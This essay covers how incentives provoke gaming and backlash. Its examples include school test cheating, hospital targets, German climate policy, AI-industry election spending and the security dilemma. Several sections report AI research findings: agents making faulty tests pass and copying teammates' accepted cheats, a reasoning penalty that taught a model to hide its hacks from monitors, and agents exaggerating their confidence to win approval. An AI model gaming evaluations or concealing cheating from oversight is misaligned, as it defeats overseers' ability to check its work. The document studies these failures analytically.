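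Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, prove a similar result for an agent, such as an AI system, that reports how likely its proposed action is to succeed. The agent gains from being accurate and from having the action approved. For example, the penalty for a false report might be the square of the gap between the report and the agent's belief, and the gain from approval might be 0.04. A principal who wants to approve actions with at least a 60 per cent chance of success should then set the bar at 80 per cent. An agent that believes the chance is 55 per cent would lose 0.0625 by claiming 80 per cent, more than the 0.04 it would gain from approval. An agent that believes the chance is 70 per cent would lose only 0.01, so it exaggerates and gets approval.

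This remedy fails if approval is worth too much. In the example, an agent at 60 per cent loses at most 0.16 by claiming certainty. If approval is worth more than that, no bar can keep out agents just below 60. The remedy also relies on everyone facing the same cost. If some borrowers can inflate their scores at half the usual cost, they can add 30 points, and a bar of 75 lets them in from 45 upwards. Raising the bar further would shut out honest borrowers who face the full cost.

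### Test scores in Chicago and waiting times in England

Around the year 2000, American schools offered large rewards for test results. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* notes that California offered some teachers up to $25,000 for big gains in scores, while other states made whole staffs reapply for their jobs after years of poor results.

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for teachers and administrators in Chicago who had altered their pupils' answer sheets. Using Iowa Test results for grades 3 to 7, they searched for classrooms with both unexpected swings in scores and suspicious patterns of answers. A false gain should vanish when the pupils next take a test and nobody alters their answers, and someone who corrects many answer sheets in a hurry may leave the same run of answers on several of them.

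They estimated that serious cheating happened in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. They also found that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives, as one would expect if teachers were weighing the reward against the risk.

The method then passed a direct test, which Jacob and Levitt describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers*. In spring 2002, Chicago retested more than 100 classrooms that they had chosen using the method. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms they suspected of cheating. Classrooms that had made large gains without looking suspicious kept them, and so did classrooms chosen at random. The city's gains were therefore partly real and partly invented. The retest doesn't show how the testing regime affected learning overall, because teachers can also neglect material the test leaves out, which a second version of the same test wouldn't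 detect.

England's hospital targets produced both gaming and real gains. In the 2000s, the government told emergency departments to deal with nearly all patients within four hours. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes patients waiting in queues of ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of seeing them within the limit.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye studied the same target in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018) and found that unusually many patients left the emergency department just before the four-hour mark. They compared the actual spread of waiting times with an estimate of the spread without the target, and concluded that the target shortened waits by 19 minutes for the patients it affected. Doctors also admitted more people to hospital wards, which was expensive. Yet mortality fell by 14 per cent among affected patients, and the evidence suggested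 that the shorter waits were responsible.

*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper and colleagues, 2010) compared waits for planned treatment in England with those in Scotland, which did not have England's waiting-time targets. The targets shortened waits in England, and the study found no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely watched care or that patients left hospital in worse health.

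This is good evidence against the idea that strong targets always backfire. One likely reason is that waiting time is close to what patients care about, and the main way to shorten a wait is to treat somebody sooner. A test score is a less direct sign of what a child has learnt, and a teacher can change it by altering the child's answers.

### AI systems and incomplete evaluation

AI researchers call this kind of gaming reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting gaps in the evaluation. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to it. In the model, an AI agent divides a fixed budget of effort, such as computing time, among several qualities of its work, and gives a weight of λ to the evaluation and 1 − λ to what the designer wants.

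Suppose the designer cares equally about two qualities, the evaluation scores only one of them, and the value of each is again the square root of the effort spent on it. With 100 units of effort, an even split is best and gives a total of 14.1. If λ is 0.5, the agent spends 80 units on the scored quality and 20 on the other, and the total is 13.4. If λ is 0.9, the split is about 99 to 1 and the total drops to 10.9. A heavier emphasis on the score backfires here because the budget is fixed, so effort added to one quality is taken from the other.

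Wang and Huang prove that under their assumptions a quality outside the evaluation never gets more than its ideal share, and that the designer always ends up with less than the best possible total. Their conclusion that reward hacking is inevitable under any finite evaluation goes further than their model supports. A single number that added the qualities in the right proportions would be a finite evaluation and would cause no distortion. Distortion arises when the evaluation leaves something out, which is likely for complicated work but does not follow from the evaluation being finite.

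Their formula for predicting which qualities will suffer also needs a correction. It divides the agent's weight on a quality by the designer's weight, and predicts that the agent will put too little effort into any quality whose ratio is below 1. If the evaluation in the example with λ = 0.5 gave the one quality it measures a weight of 0.8 instead of 1, the ratio would be 0.9, yet that quality would get 76 units instead of the ideal 50. With a fixed budget, whether a quality gets too little effort depends on how its ratio compares with the others.

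A second proof concerns agents that use many tools. Each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking, so the number of things to check grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every pair interacts, ten tools create 55 things to check and a hundred create 5,050. A team that checks five things per tool would cover 91 per cent in the first case and 10 per cent in the second.

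In both proofs the agent takes the evaluation as given, which Wang and Huang call the Goodhart regime. They contrast it with a Campbell regime, in which the agent also degrades the evaluation, for instance by producing work that is harder to assess. Better evaluation helps in the Goodhart regime, but the agent may undo the improvement in the Campbell regime.

The two claims about the Campbell regime are conjectures. The first is that agents start to degrade their evaluations once they pass some level of capability. The second, called the capability trap, is that just above that level a more capable agent may leave the designer worse off. Both assume that evaluations cover less of an agent's work as the agent becomes more capable. The proof of the first is incomplete, the second depends on the first, and neither has experimental support.

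### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Developers can also degrade an evaluation by training against it. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text to catch cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

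Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, wording related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the model's reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

For every 100 hacks at the start, 89 were open and 11 were silent. If the total grew by 26 per cent, about 80 would have been open and 46 silent by the end. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while open ones fell by only a tenth. A developer who tracked only the wording would have thought the penalty was working very well.

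In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly strong evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra hacking, which might have increased anyway as the model learnt what earned a reward.

A penalty can have this effect even if nobody designed it to discourage talk of cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tested a common penalty that keeps a model's output close to what it produced before training. The model learnt to hack while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. A plausible explanation is that the original model rarely wrote about cheating, so the penalty discouraged such text.

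### How cheating spreads

Gaming a measure becomes easier once someone else has shown how. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents on programming problems. Each problem had visible tests, one of which had a wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test cases, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents cheated by making the faulty test pass anyway.

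Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents got this sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated. When team agents got an empty record of past work but not the sentence, 4 out of 68 did. Both groups had the same rule against cheating, so telling agents how the measure worked was enough to make more of them cheat.

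After the first round, agents could read their teammates' earlier code. Of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. In a separate experiment with the same model, one accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent, and three raised it to 100 per cent.

Vaid offers two explanations, and the evidence suggests that both are partly right. The first is that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. They copied identical code far more often when it was marked as accepted in the record than when it was marked as rejected. The second is that a cheat shows agents a method they can use, and many agents copied rejected cheats too. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated.

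Vaid also planted a single persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. But when the networks moved on to a new problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In another experiment, agents who had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a second problem within the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for other agents. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

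The results may not hold for every model. About four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

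Similar cases have occurred outside such controlled experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that picked up false mathematical proofs from a shared library, which stored every proof the checker accepted. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* urges caution about another incident, in which agents shared exploits on a message board. The agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have influenced them less than it seems. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem by assigning which agents see a cheat.

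If people behave in the same way, gaming may stay limited for a long time and then grow quickly. A manager who raises a bonus and sees little gaming has learnt only that few people have found a way to game it so far.

### Remedies and how they fail

The most direct way to prevent gaming is to keep the measure secret. The consulting firm in the road example couldn't have picked its shortlist without knowing the errors in the city's score. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) points out that secrecy works only if people understand the goal well enough to pursue it without seeing the measure. Secrecy also wears off, because people work out the measure by watching who gets rewarded. Managers whose own results depend on the score also have a reason to leak it.

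AI developers can hide some of their tests, and Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes these hidden tests. But a model may suspect that they exist. OpenAI has published the reasoning of a model that, given an impossible coding task, considered whether hidden tests would run later and what they would catch. If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, it may behave differently when it is sure there isn't one.

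Changing the measure regularly slows this learning. Schools, for example, write new exam questions each year, although pupils still study the usual types of question. An organisation can go further and choose the measure, or the weights on its parts, after people have acted. Manheim warns that this can look unfair and lets dishonest officials favour their friends. Choosing late also delays feedback. Choosing the weights by lottery prevents favouritism, but random weights match the goal less well than deliberate ones.

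Audits can work well, as the retests in Chicago did, but they have to become stricter as the reward grows. Suppose cheating brings in 100 and auditors catch one case in ten. Someone who is caught loses the 100 and pays a penalty. Cheating pays on average unless the penalty is at least 900, and if the reward doubles, the penalty has to double too. An employer who raises a bonus without strengthening the audits makes cheating more attractive.

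An audit may also come too late to stop a method from spreading. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell only from 96 to 68 per cent. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. With a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record didn't say whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82 per cent when it said the system had accepted it. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help, though it seems an obvious thing to try.

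Using several measures helps with the multitask problem. A school that tests only reading and arithmetic gives art no weight, so Manheim argues that even a crude measure of art may be worth adding. But new measures don't help if people can game them all in the same way. A teacher who alters answers on a reading test can do the same on a science test. Each extra measure also brings its own loopholes and makes it harder for people to tell what the organisation wants. Human judges can catch things the measures leave out, but people can game their judgement too, by flattering them.

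Weaker rewards give people less reason to cheat or neglect other work. But they also reduce honest effort, and the English targets suggest that this loss can be large. A common compromise is to reward people for reaching a standard but not for exceeding it. Manheim says that this can stop salespeople from pestering customers for one more sale, but can also make people complacent once they reach the standard.

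A standard can also put intense pressure on people who fall just short of it. Jacob and Levitt single out such cutoffs as likely to produce cheating, and the four-hour target changed doctors' decisions most for patients close to the limit. A limit can even increase the behaviour it was meant to restrict. Manheim cites the limit on airline crews' working hours, which some airlines came to treat as a target, so crews may now work longer than they did before anyone counted their hours.

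## When a campaign creates its own opposition

Better audits don't reduce opposition from people who dislike the goal, or who accept it but object to how pursuing it affects them. A driver may care about clean air and still resent a ban on her car. She wants the city to weaken or repeal the ban, and making it stricter gives her more reason to push for that.

In *Limiting Policy Backlash*, Patashnik (2019) says that policy backlash occurs when people or organisations mobilise against a policy during or after its enactment, which weakens its supporters and makes the policy less likely to last or expand. Such backlash may weaken a policy without ending it, as when opponents of a new tax get the rate cut by a third.

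The political scientist Patashnik said on the podcast Trending Globally that backlash has three conditions. People need a motive, which they have if a policy harms them or threatens something they value. They also need the means to act, such as money and knowledge of how politics works. Finally, they need a political opportunity, such as a sympathetic party or an upcoming election.

Campaigners tend to notice motive, because angry people are loud, but a change in either of the other conditions can turn an old grievance into a movement. Landlords may dislike a rent law for ten years and do nothing until a party that agrees with them wins seats on the council. The law's supporters might then blame something they did recently, even though only the landlords' opportunity had changed.

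### A public that wants less as it gets more

Support for a policy can fall after a successful campaign even if nobody has changed their mind. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien explained how in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). In his model, the public has a preferred level of a policy, P*, and compares it with the actual level, P. What people tell a pollster who asks whether they want more or less is the difference:

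R = P* − P.

Suppose the average voter wants a city to spend 60 million a year on cycle lanes, and the city spends 40 million. R, the preferred spending minus the actual spending, is 20 million, so most people say they want more. A campaign then gets the city to spend 70 million a year. R is now −10 million and most people say they want less, although the average voter still wants to spend 60 million.

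Wlezien tested the model on American surveys from the 1970s to the early 1990s. When defence budgets rose, public support for further increases fell, and he found a similar pattern for social programmes taken together. The effect depends on people noticing what the government does, so it should be weaker for obscure policies.

A thermostatic response limits what a campaign gains but doesn't leave it worse off than when it started. If the voters in the example get their way, spending settles at 60 million, which is 20 million more than before the campaign. For spending to end up below 40 million, the campaign would have to lower P* itself, perhaps by making cyclists so unpopular that the average voter now wants to spend only 30 million. Both cases produce the same headline about falling support, but a pollster can tell them apart by asking people what level of spending they want instead of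 whether they want more or less.

### Where organisations against climate policy appear

Climate policy has attracted organised opponents in many countries. One explanation is that oil companies and heavy industry stand to lose money. A competing explanation is that strong environmental policy provokes opposition by making the issue more prominent and threatening people's identities as well as their incomes.

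Furuta and Bromley (2025) compared the two in *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions*. They listed 548 think tanks, trade associations and other non-profit groups that had taken part in activity against climate action. The groups were in 51 countries, though 350 were American. They then estimated how a country's chance of having at least one such group varied with its environmental policy and its economy, using yearly data from 1990 to 2018 for 162 to 164 countries.

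All four measures of environmental commitment were associated with a higher chance of a country having a group: international agreements in force, the age of the environment ministry, the number of environmental organisations, and the number of climate laws. With other factors at their averages, the predicted chance was 50 per cent for the countries with the strongest commitments and below 20 per cent for those with the weakest. Countries that emitted more greenhouse gas per person were no more likely to have a group, and countries with larger oil revenues were less likely to have one.

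Some of these groups say they are reacting to policy. Friends of Science, founded in Canada in 2002, said its purpose was to challenge the "questionable science" and economic harm of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting emissions.

The statistics are weaker evidence about timing than they might appear. Furuta and Bromley couldn't find out when each group began to oppose climate action, so they used its founding year and dated any group founded before 1990 to 1990. As a result, 25 of the 51 countries have a group from the first year of the data. For these countries, the figures cannot show whether policy or opposition came first. Their sources also include lists compiled by climate campaigners, who may find more opponents in countries where they are more active.

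Economic interest may still affect how large the opposition becomes. When Furuta and Bromley counted the groups in each country instead of checking whether there was at least one, some of their models did link higher emissions to more groups. Their results support the claim that environmental policy attracts organised opponents, but leave open whether those opponents have weakened climate policy.

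### Being asked and being made to

Compulsion is one plausible reason people come to oppose a campaign. Economists use the term control aversion for the tendency to be less willing to do something when made to do it. Schmelz and Bowles (2026), in *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design*, measured it in a representative survey of 3,306 Germans.

Each person rated, from 0 to 4, how far they agreed with giving up the use of a car in city centres if the government strongly recommended it but left it voluntary, and how far they agreed if the government banned car use there and checked compliance. A lower score for the ban than for the recommendation counted as control aversion. The survey covered five climate policies and, for about 60 per cent of the sample, five Covid policies.

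One of the largest differences was over a 21°C limit in the living room. If the limit was voluntary, 63 per cent of people agreed with keeping to it, but only 25 per cent did if the government enforced it. The share who didn't agree at all rose from 11 to 43 per cent.

On average, the drop in agreement was 52 per cent greater for the climate policies than for the Covid ones. This figure compares the sizes of the two drops and is not the share of people who object. For example, if enforcement lowered agreement with Covid rules by half a point on the scale, it would lower agreement with climate rules by about three-quarters of a point.

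Schmelz and Bowles had reason to expect the opposite. Experiments show that many people will contribute to a common cause as long as they believe others will too, and enforcement should reassure them that others will have to contribute. For masks and travel limits, enforcement did increase agreement among people who were convinced the rules worked. But people who described themselves as more altruistic tended to react worse to compulsion. A mandate may therefore reduce goodwill most among people who would have helped without one.

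The questions covered whether people were comfortable taking the action themselves, not whether they supported the policy, would obey it or would vote against the government that introduced it. Someone who resents a car ban will probably still leave the car at home, so the ban could cut driving by far more than a recommendation would. The ban backfires only if the resentment has effects that outweigh this reduction, such as helping to elect a party that abolishes the ban and several other climate policies.

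### Germany's heating law

Schmelz and Bowles ran the survey in April 2022. Germans began arguing over a real mandate of this kind in February 2023, when the newspaper *Bild* published a leaked draft from the economy ministry, led by the Green politician Robert Habeck. The draft required nearly all newly installed heating systems to run on at least 65 per cent renewable energy from January 2024, which would often mean a heat pump instead of a gas boiler. The ministry had not yet settled how much help households would get with the cost.

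The Free Democrats, who governed with the Greens and the Social Democrats, publicly attacked the draft for months. In July the Constitutional Court stopped a vote in parliament because members had not had enough time to study the bill. Parliament passed a softer version in September. It let owners keep and repair their existing boilers, and it came with subsidies of up to 70 per cent of the cost. Most existing buildings had until 2026 or 2028 to comply, when their towns were due to have local heating plans.

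Households reacted before the law took effect. According to the heating industry's association, Germans bought about 790,000 gas boilers in 2023, roughly a third more than in 2022. A boiler can last twenty years, so some of these purchases worked against the law's purpose. Heat pump sales also reached a record of about 356,000 that year, then fell to about 193,000 in 2024. But in the first half of 2025, heat pumps outsold gas boilers for the first time. The law seems to have backfired at first but not later, though these figures can't separate its effect from that of changes in gas prices and subsidies.

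The political effects are harder to establish. Support for the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) rose from about 15 per cent in polls at the start of 2023 to more than 20 per cent by the end. The party campaigned hard against the heating law, but inflation was also high and asylum applications were rising in the same months. The American think tank Third Way says the AfD and the left-wing populist party BSW have successfully linked the decline of German industry to climate policy. It also lists other causes of that decline, including the loss of cheap Russian energy and worse access to the Chinese market. If voters blame climate policy for a factory closure, their belief can hurt climate policy even when the price of gas mattered more.

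A dispute over the budget ended the coalition in November 2024, when Chancellor Olaf Scholz dismissed his finance minister, the Free Democrat Christian Lindner. People often blame the heating law instead. The quarrel over it had damaged trust between the parties and may have made the break more likely, but nobody can say by how much.

The February 2025 election doesn't fit the simple story either. The Greens, whose minister had written the law, lost about 3 percentage points. The Social Democrats lost 9, and the Free Democrats, who had fought the law from inside the government, lost 7 and dropped out of parliament. The AfD doubled its share to nearly 21 per cent. The law's supporters suffered their clearest political setback when the next government's coalition agreement promised to abolish the heating law.

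### Gay rights and the backlash that did not reach public opinion

The gay rights movement in the United States is a common example of a campaign that met a backlash. In November 2003 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled in favour of same-sex marriage, and the next year voters in 13 states approved constitutional amendments against it. Some commentators concluded that the movement had gone to court too soon and turned the public against its own cause.

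Bishin, Hayes, Incantalupo and colleagues tested this idea in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (2016). They defined opinion backlash as a large, negative and lasting change in people's views in response to an event that threatens the status quo. In online experiments, some participants read about advances in gay rights and others read about something else. They also compared attitudes before and after the Supreme Court's 2013 rulings on same-sex marriage.

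They found no backlash in the general public, among groups already inclined to dislike gay people, or among people whose personalities might make them more likely to react badly. Longer trends support this finding. Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent of Americans in 1996 to 60 per cent in 2015, a period that included many court victories and several failed attempts to reverse them.

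Reading one news item is milder than living through months of hostile campaigning, so the experiments could miss effects that build up slowly. The definition also excludes small or brief changes. Even so, if court victories regularly turned large numbers of people against gay rights, the experiments or surveys would probably have shown some trace of it.

In a later book, *Elite-Led Mobilization and Gay Rights* (2021), the same team argued that leaders of religious and conservative organisations drive the opposition. These leaders already opposed gay rights, and they use a court ruling or a new law to raise money and get supporters to vote. On this account, they largely create what looks like a spontaneous public reaction.

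This explains how a movement can lose while average opinion stays the same. Suppose a town has 10,000 voters, of whom 55 per cent support a measure and 45 per cent oppose it. If 40 per cent of each side votes, the measure wins by 2,200 to 1,800. If opponents then organise and half of them vote, while turnout among supporters stays the same, the measure loses by 2,250 to 2,200, although nobody has changed sides.

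Something similar happened in Iowa. The state's Supreme Court unanimously legalised same-sex marriage in 2009. A year later, after a campaign partly funded by national conservative groups, voters removed all three justices who were up for a retention vote, but the ruling stood.

Furuta and Bromley counted organisations, while Bishin and colleagues measured opinions, so their results don't contradict each other. But comparing them raises doubt about whether campaigns cause opponents to organise. If leaders were going to organise anyway and just chose a convenient moment, the campaign affected when they acted more than whether they did. A campaign creates its own opposition only to the extent that it leads people to do things they would not otherwise have done. A movement that stays quiet to avoid provoking determined opponents may give up gains and face the same opponents later.

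### The contest over AI regulation

The American fight over AI regulation may include two cases of countermobilisation, the second in response to the first. By 2025 several states had passed or were considering laws on AI. In May the House passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing such laws for ten years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the network began with about $100 million and supports a single set of light national rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and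 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

The push for state regulation probably helped create this network, since its main aim is to override state laws. But the industry had other reasons to enter politics. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) describes AI donors as closely following the cryptocurrency industry, which had already spent heavily on elections to resist regulation. In Patashnik's terms, the state laws gave the donors a motive, and they already had the means and a tested method. They might well have spent money on the 2026 elections without the state laws, though perhaps less and on different candidates.

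*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that a rival network, Public First, which favours stricter rules, launched a few months later to counter Leading the Future's influence. Its donors include Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Anthropic has given millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money isn't used on elections. This is a well-documented response effect, because Public First's stated purpose was to oppose the first network.

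The two sides opposed each other in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in June 2026. Alex Bores, a state assembly member, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total for the two networks, $21.3 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

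Leading the Future could call Bores's defeat a success, since it wanted to punish him and other politicians may have noticed. But the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so it is unclear whether the network got any closer to lighter rules. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), though he has an obvious interest in saying so. We also don't know whether the money decided the race, because Bores lost with nearly twice as much AI money supporting him as opposing him.

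The spending also drew opposition inside OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, describes employees criticising Brockman's gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. A group of them pledged more than $200,000 to another rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. In June, Brockman told staff that he felt terrible about the distraction and had no plans to give more. The Guardrails Alliance attributed his decision to pressure from inside and outside the company. Even so, the $25 million he withheld was only half of what the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gave.

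After the primaries, the AI networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested seats in the general election. The most that Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

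The AI money may not have caused that defeat, because Democrats were winning all over the country. According to Franzen (2026), *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, they took both chambers of Congress and won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932. Republicans backed by either AI network were likely to struggle anyway. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, which suggests that many people disliked what the industry was building, regardless of who paid for campaign advertisements.

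Polls also make it hard to argue that AI decided the election. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a national poll in which fewer than 0.5 per cent of voters named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote. The Democrats' campaign committee still included AI or data centres in its suggested messages for almost half of the key House contests. A small group of voters who care intensely can matter in a close race, but nobody has shown that they changed a result in this election.

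Win rates are a poor guide to whether this kind of spending works, because a committee can raise its rate by giving small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that AI donors imitated, advertised a win rate of about 92 per cent. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

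At most, the record shows that the industry's push created an organised and well-funded opponent, lost the industry some goodwill among AI workers, and gave at least one candidate material for attacks. Those effects are enough to have made the push less effective. Showing that it backfired would require evidence that AI companies now face stricter rules than they would have faced if they had spent less.

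### Remedies for countermobilisation

Most remedies try to reduce opponents' motive, since a government that wants to remain democratic can't do much to take away their means and opportunity. One way is to make the cost harder to see, and Patashnik's strategies for preventing backlash include relying more on low-visibility taxes. He accepts that no strategy fully neutralises opposing coalitions, but thinks his can "load the dice in favor of sustainable change".

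Schmelz and Bowles cite Ireland's highly visible tax on plastic shopping bags as a success. After Ireland introduced the small tax in 2002, bag use almost disappeared, apparently because the charge reminded shoppers of values they already held. Visible charges may suit costs that people can easily avoid, as shoppers could by bringing a bag. A less visible charge may suit heating, because reminding people of a bill they can't reduce is more likely to make them angry. But people who later discover a hidden cost may trust the government less.

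Good alternatives may make a rule feel less like a loss of freedom. Of the five climate policies in the German survey, limits on short flights provoked control aversion in the fewest people, and Schmelz and Bowles suggest that decent train connections may be the reason. For every climate policy, the feeling that a mandate "restricts my freedom" was the best predictor of a negative reaction. Fewer than half of people felt this way about any of the policies, from 25 per cent for flights to 48 per cent for meat. These are correlations, so they don't prove that building more railways would reduce resentment.

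Compensation has stronger evidence behind it. *The Political Consequences of Green Policies* (Colantone, Di Lonardo, Margalit and colleagues, 2024) studied a ban on older, more polluting cars in Milan. Owners of the banned cars became more likely to vote for the Lega, a right-wing party that opposed the ban, than owners of similar cars that were still allowed, but those who received compensation from the local government did not. The affected drivers had not turned against environmental protection in general, which suggests that their main grievance was the money they lost.

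The order in which people learn about a policy probably matters too. Germans heard in February 2023 that they might have to replace a gas boiler with something much more expensive, and learned only later what help they would get. By then opponents had had time to portray the law as a threat to people's savings. The German case suggests that people have less to fear when a government offers the subsidy and trains enough installers before announcing a deadline, though one case can't establish this.

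Persuasion is less promising. Schmelz and Bowles tried presenting the climate rules as a way to stop others from avoiding their share, and as a shared moral duty, but neither changed people's answers. Trust in public institutions was modestly associated with better reactions. Believing that a policy works was more strongly associated with accepting it, except for limits on meat and room temperature. But people may doubt that a policy works because they oppose it, since a keen driver has a motive to believe that car bans are useless.

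Schmelz and Bowles still see a use for mandates. Bowles told Mother Jones (2026) that they can sometimes "get you over a hump" but have drawbacks. The paper explains the hump with a model of electric car adoption. Electric cars become cheaper to own as more people buy them, because factories produce on a larger scale and charging stations become profitable. A temporary ban on conventional cars in city centres could then start a shift to electric cars that continues after the ban ends.

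Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a conventional car costs 100 to own. An electric car costs 130 when almost nobody has one, and the cost falls steadily to 80 as everyone switches. Buyers will pay an average of 5 extra for a greener car, and the amounts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If half of all cars are electric, an electric car costs 105 and exactly half of buyers choose one, so the share stays at half. If the share starts above half, it climbs to about 99 per cent, and if it starts below half, it falls to about 1 per cent.

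Now the city bans conventional cars from the centre, which adds 30 to the cost of owning one. The ban also annoys people, so the average buyer's willingness to pay extra drops by 10. Even so, 31 per cent of buyers choose an electric car at once, and the share keeps rising as electric cars get cheaper. When the city can safely lift the ban depends on how much of the resentment remains afterwards.

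| Lasting fall in willingness to pay | Electric share needed before the ban can end | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 50% | about 99% |
| 5 | above 71% | about 97% |
| 10 | no share is enough | close to 0% |

In the last case, buyers start going back to conventional cars as soon as the ban ends, however long it has been in place. So the city would have to keep the ban permanently and win every election fought over it. In the Covid surveys, two years of restrictions did little to reduce people's aversion to them, so a city shouldn't count on drivers getting used to a ban.

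## When rivals match every effort

Compensation can calm a driver who has lost the use of her car, but it does little for a rival who wants the same thing as the actor or wants to be safe from the actor. Such rivals react because each side's gains leave the other worse off, even if they do not object to the actor's goal or methods.

A British officer, W. G. Nicholson, worked through a case of this in 1903. Britain and Russia could each build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. A British line alone would make India easier to defend, and a Russian line alone would make it easier to attack. If both countries built one, the effects would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money without making India any safer. Nicholson recommended building. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis points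 out that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

### The security dilemma

States face a security dilemma when the steps they take to protect themselves make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours, but a navy strong enough to protect Britain's imports could also raid other countries' coasts and seize their trade, whatever Britain intended.

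Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two conditions, the first of which is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If a state can offset a rival's extra dollar of weapons with fifty cents of defences, the rival has less to respond to in turn, and the arms race dies out. If doing so takes two dollars, each response can be larger than the last. An advantage for attack also makes crises more dangerous, because whoever strikes first is likely to win.

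The other condition is whether states can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. A state can't invade with fortresses, so one that buys only fortresses doesn't worry its neighbours much. A state that buys heavy mobile guns gives its neighbours some warning of a possible attack. The two conditions combine into four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
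| States can't tell the two apart | Arms races and pressure to strike first | A milder dilemma, which Jervis thinks fits most of history |
| States can tell the two apart | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and peaceful states get a warning | The safest situation |

Later work disputes the idea that a shift towards defence always helps. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence is much stronger, as Jervis would expect, but they do worst somewhere between strong defence and strong attack, so a further shift towards attack from there can leave them better off. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery, 2006) argues that an advantage for defence makes it harder for a peaceful state to prove that it is peaceful, because every state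 then buys defensive weapons and only a large concession is convincing.

### Richardson's equations

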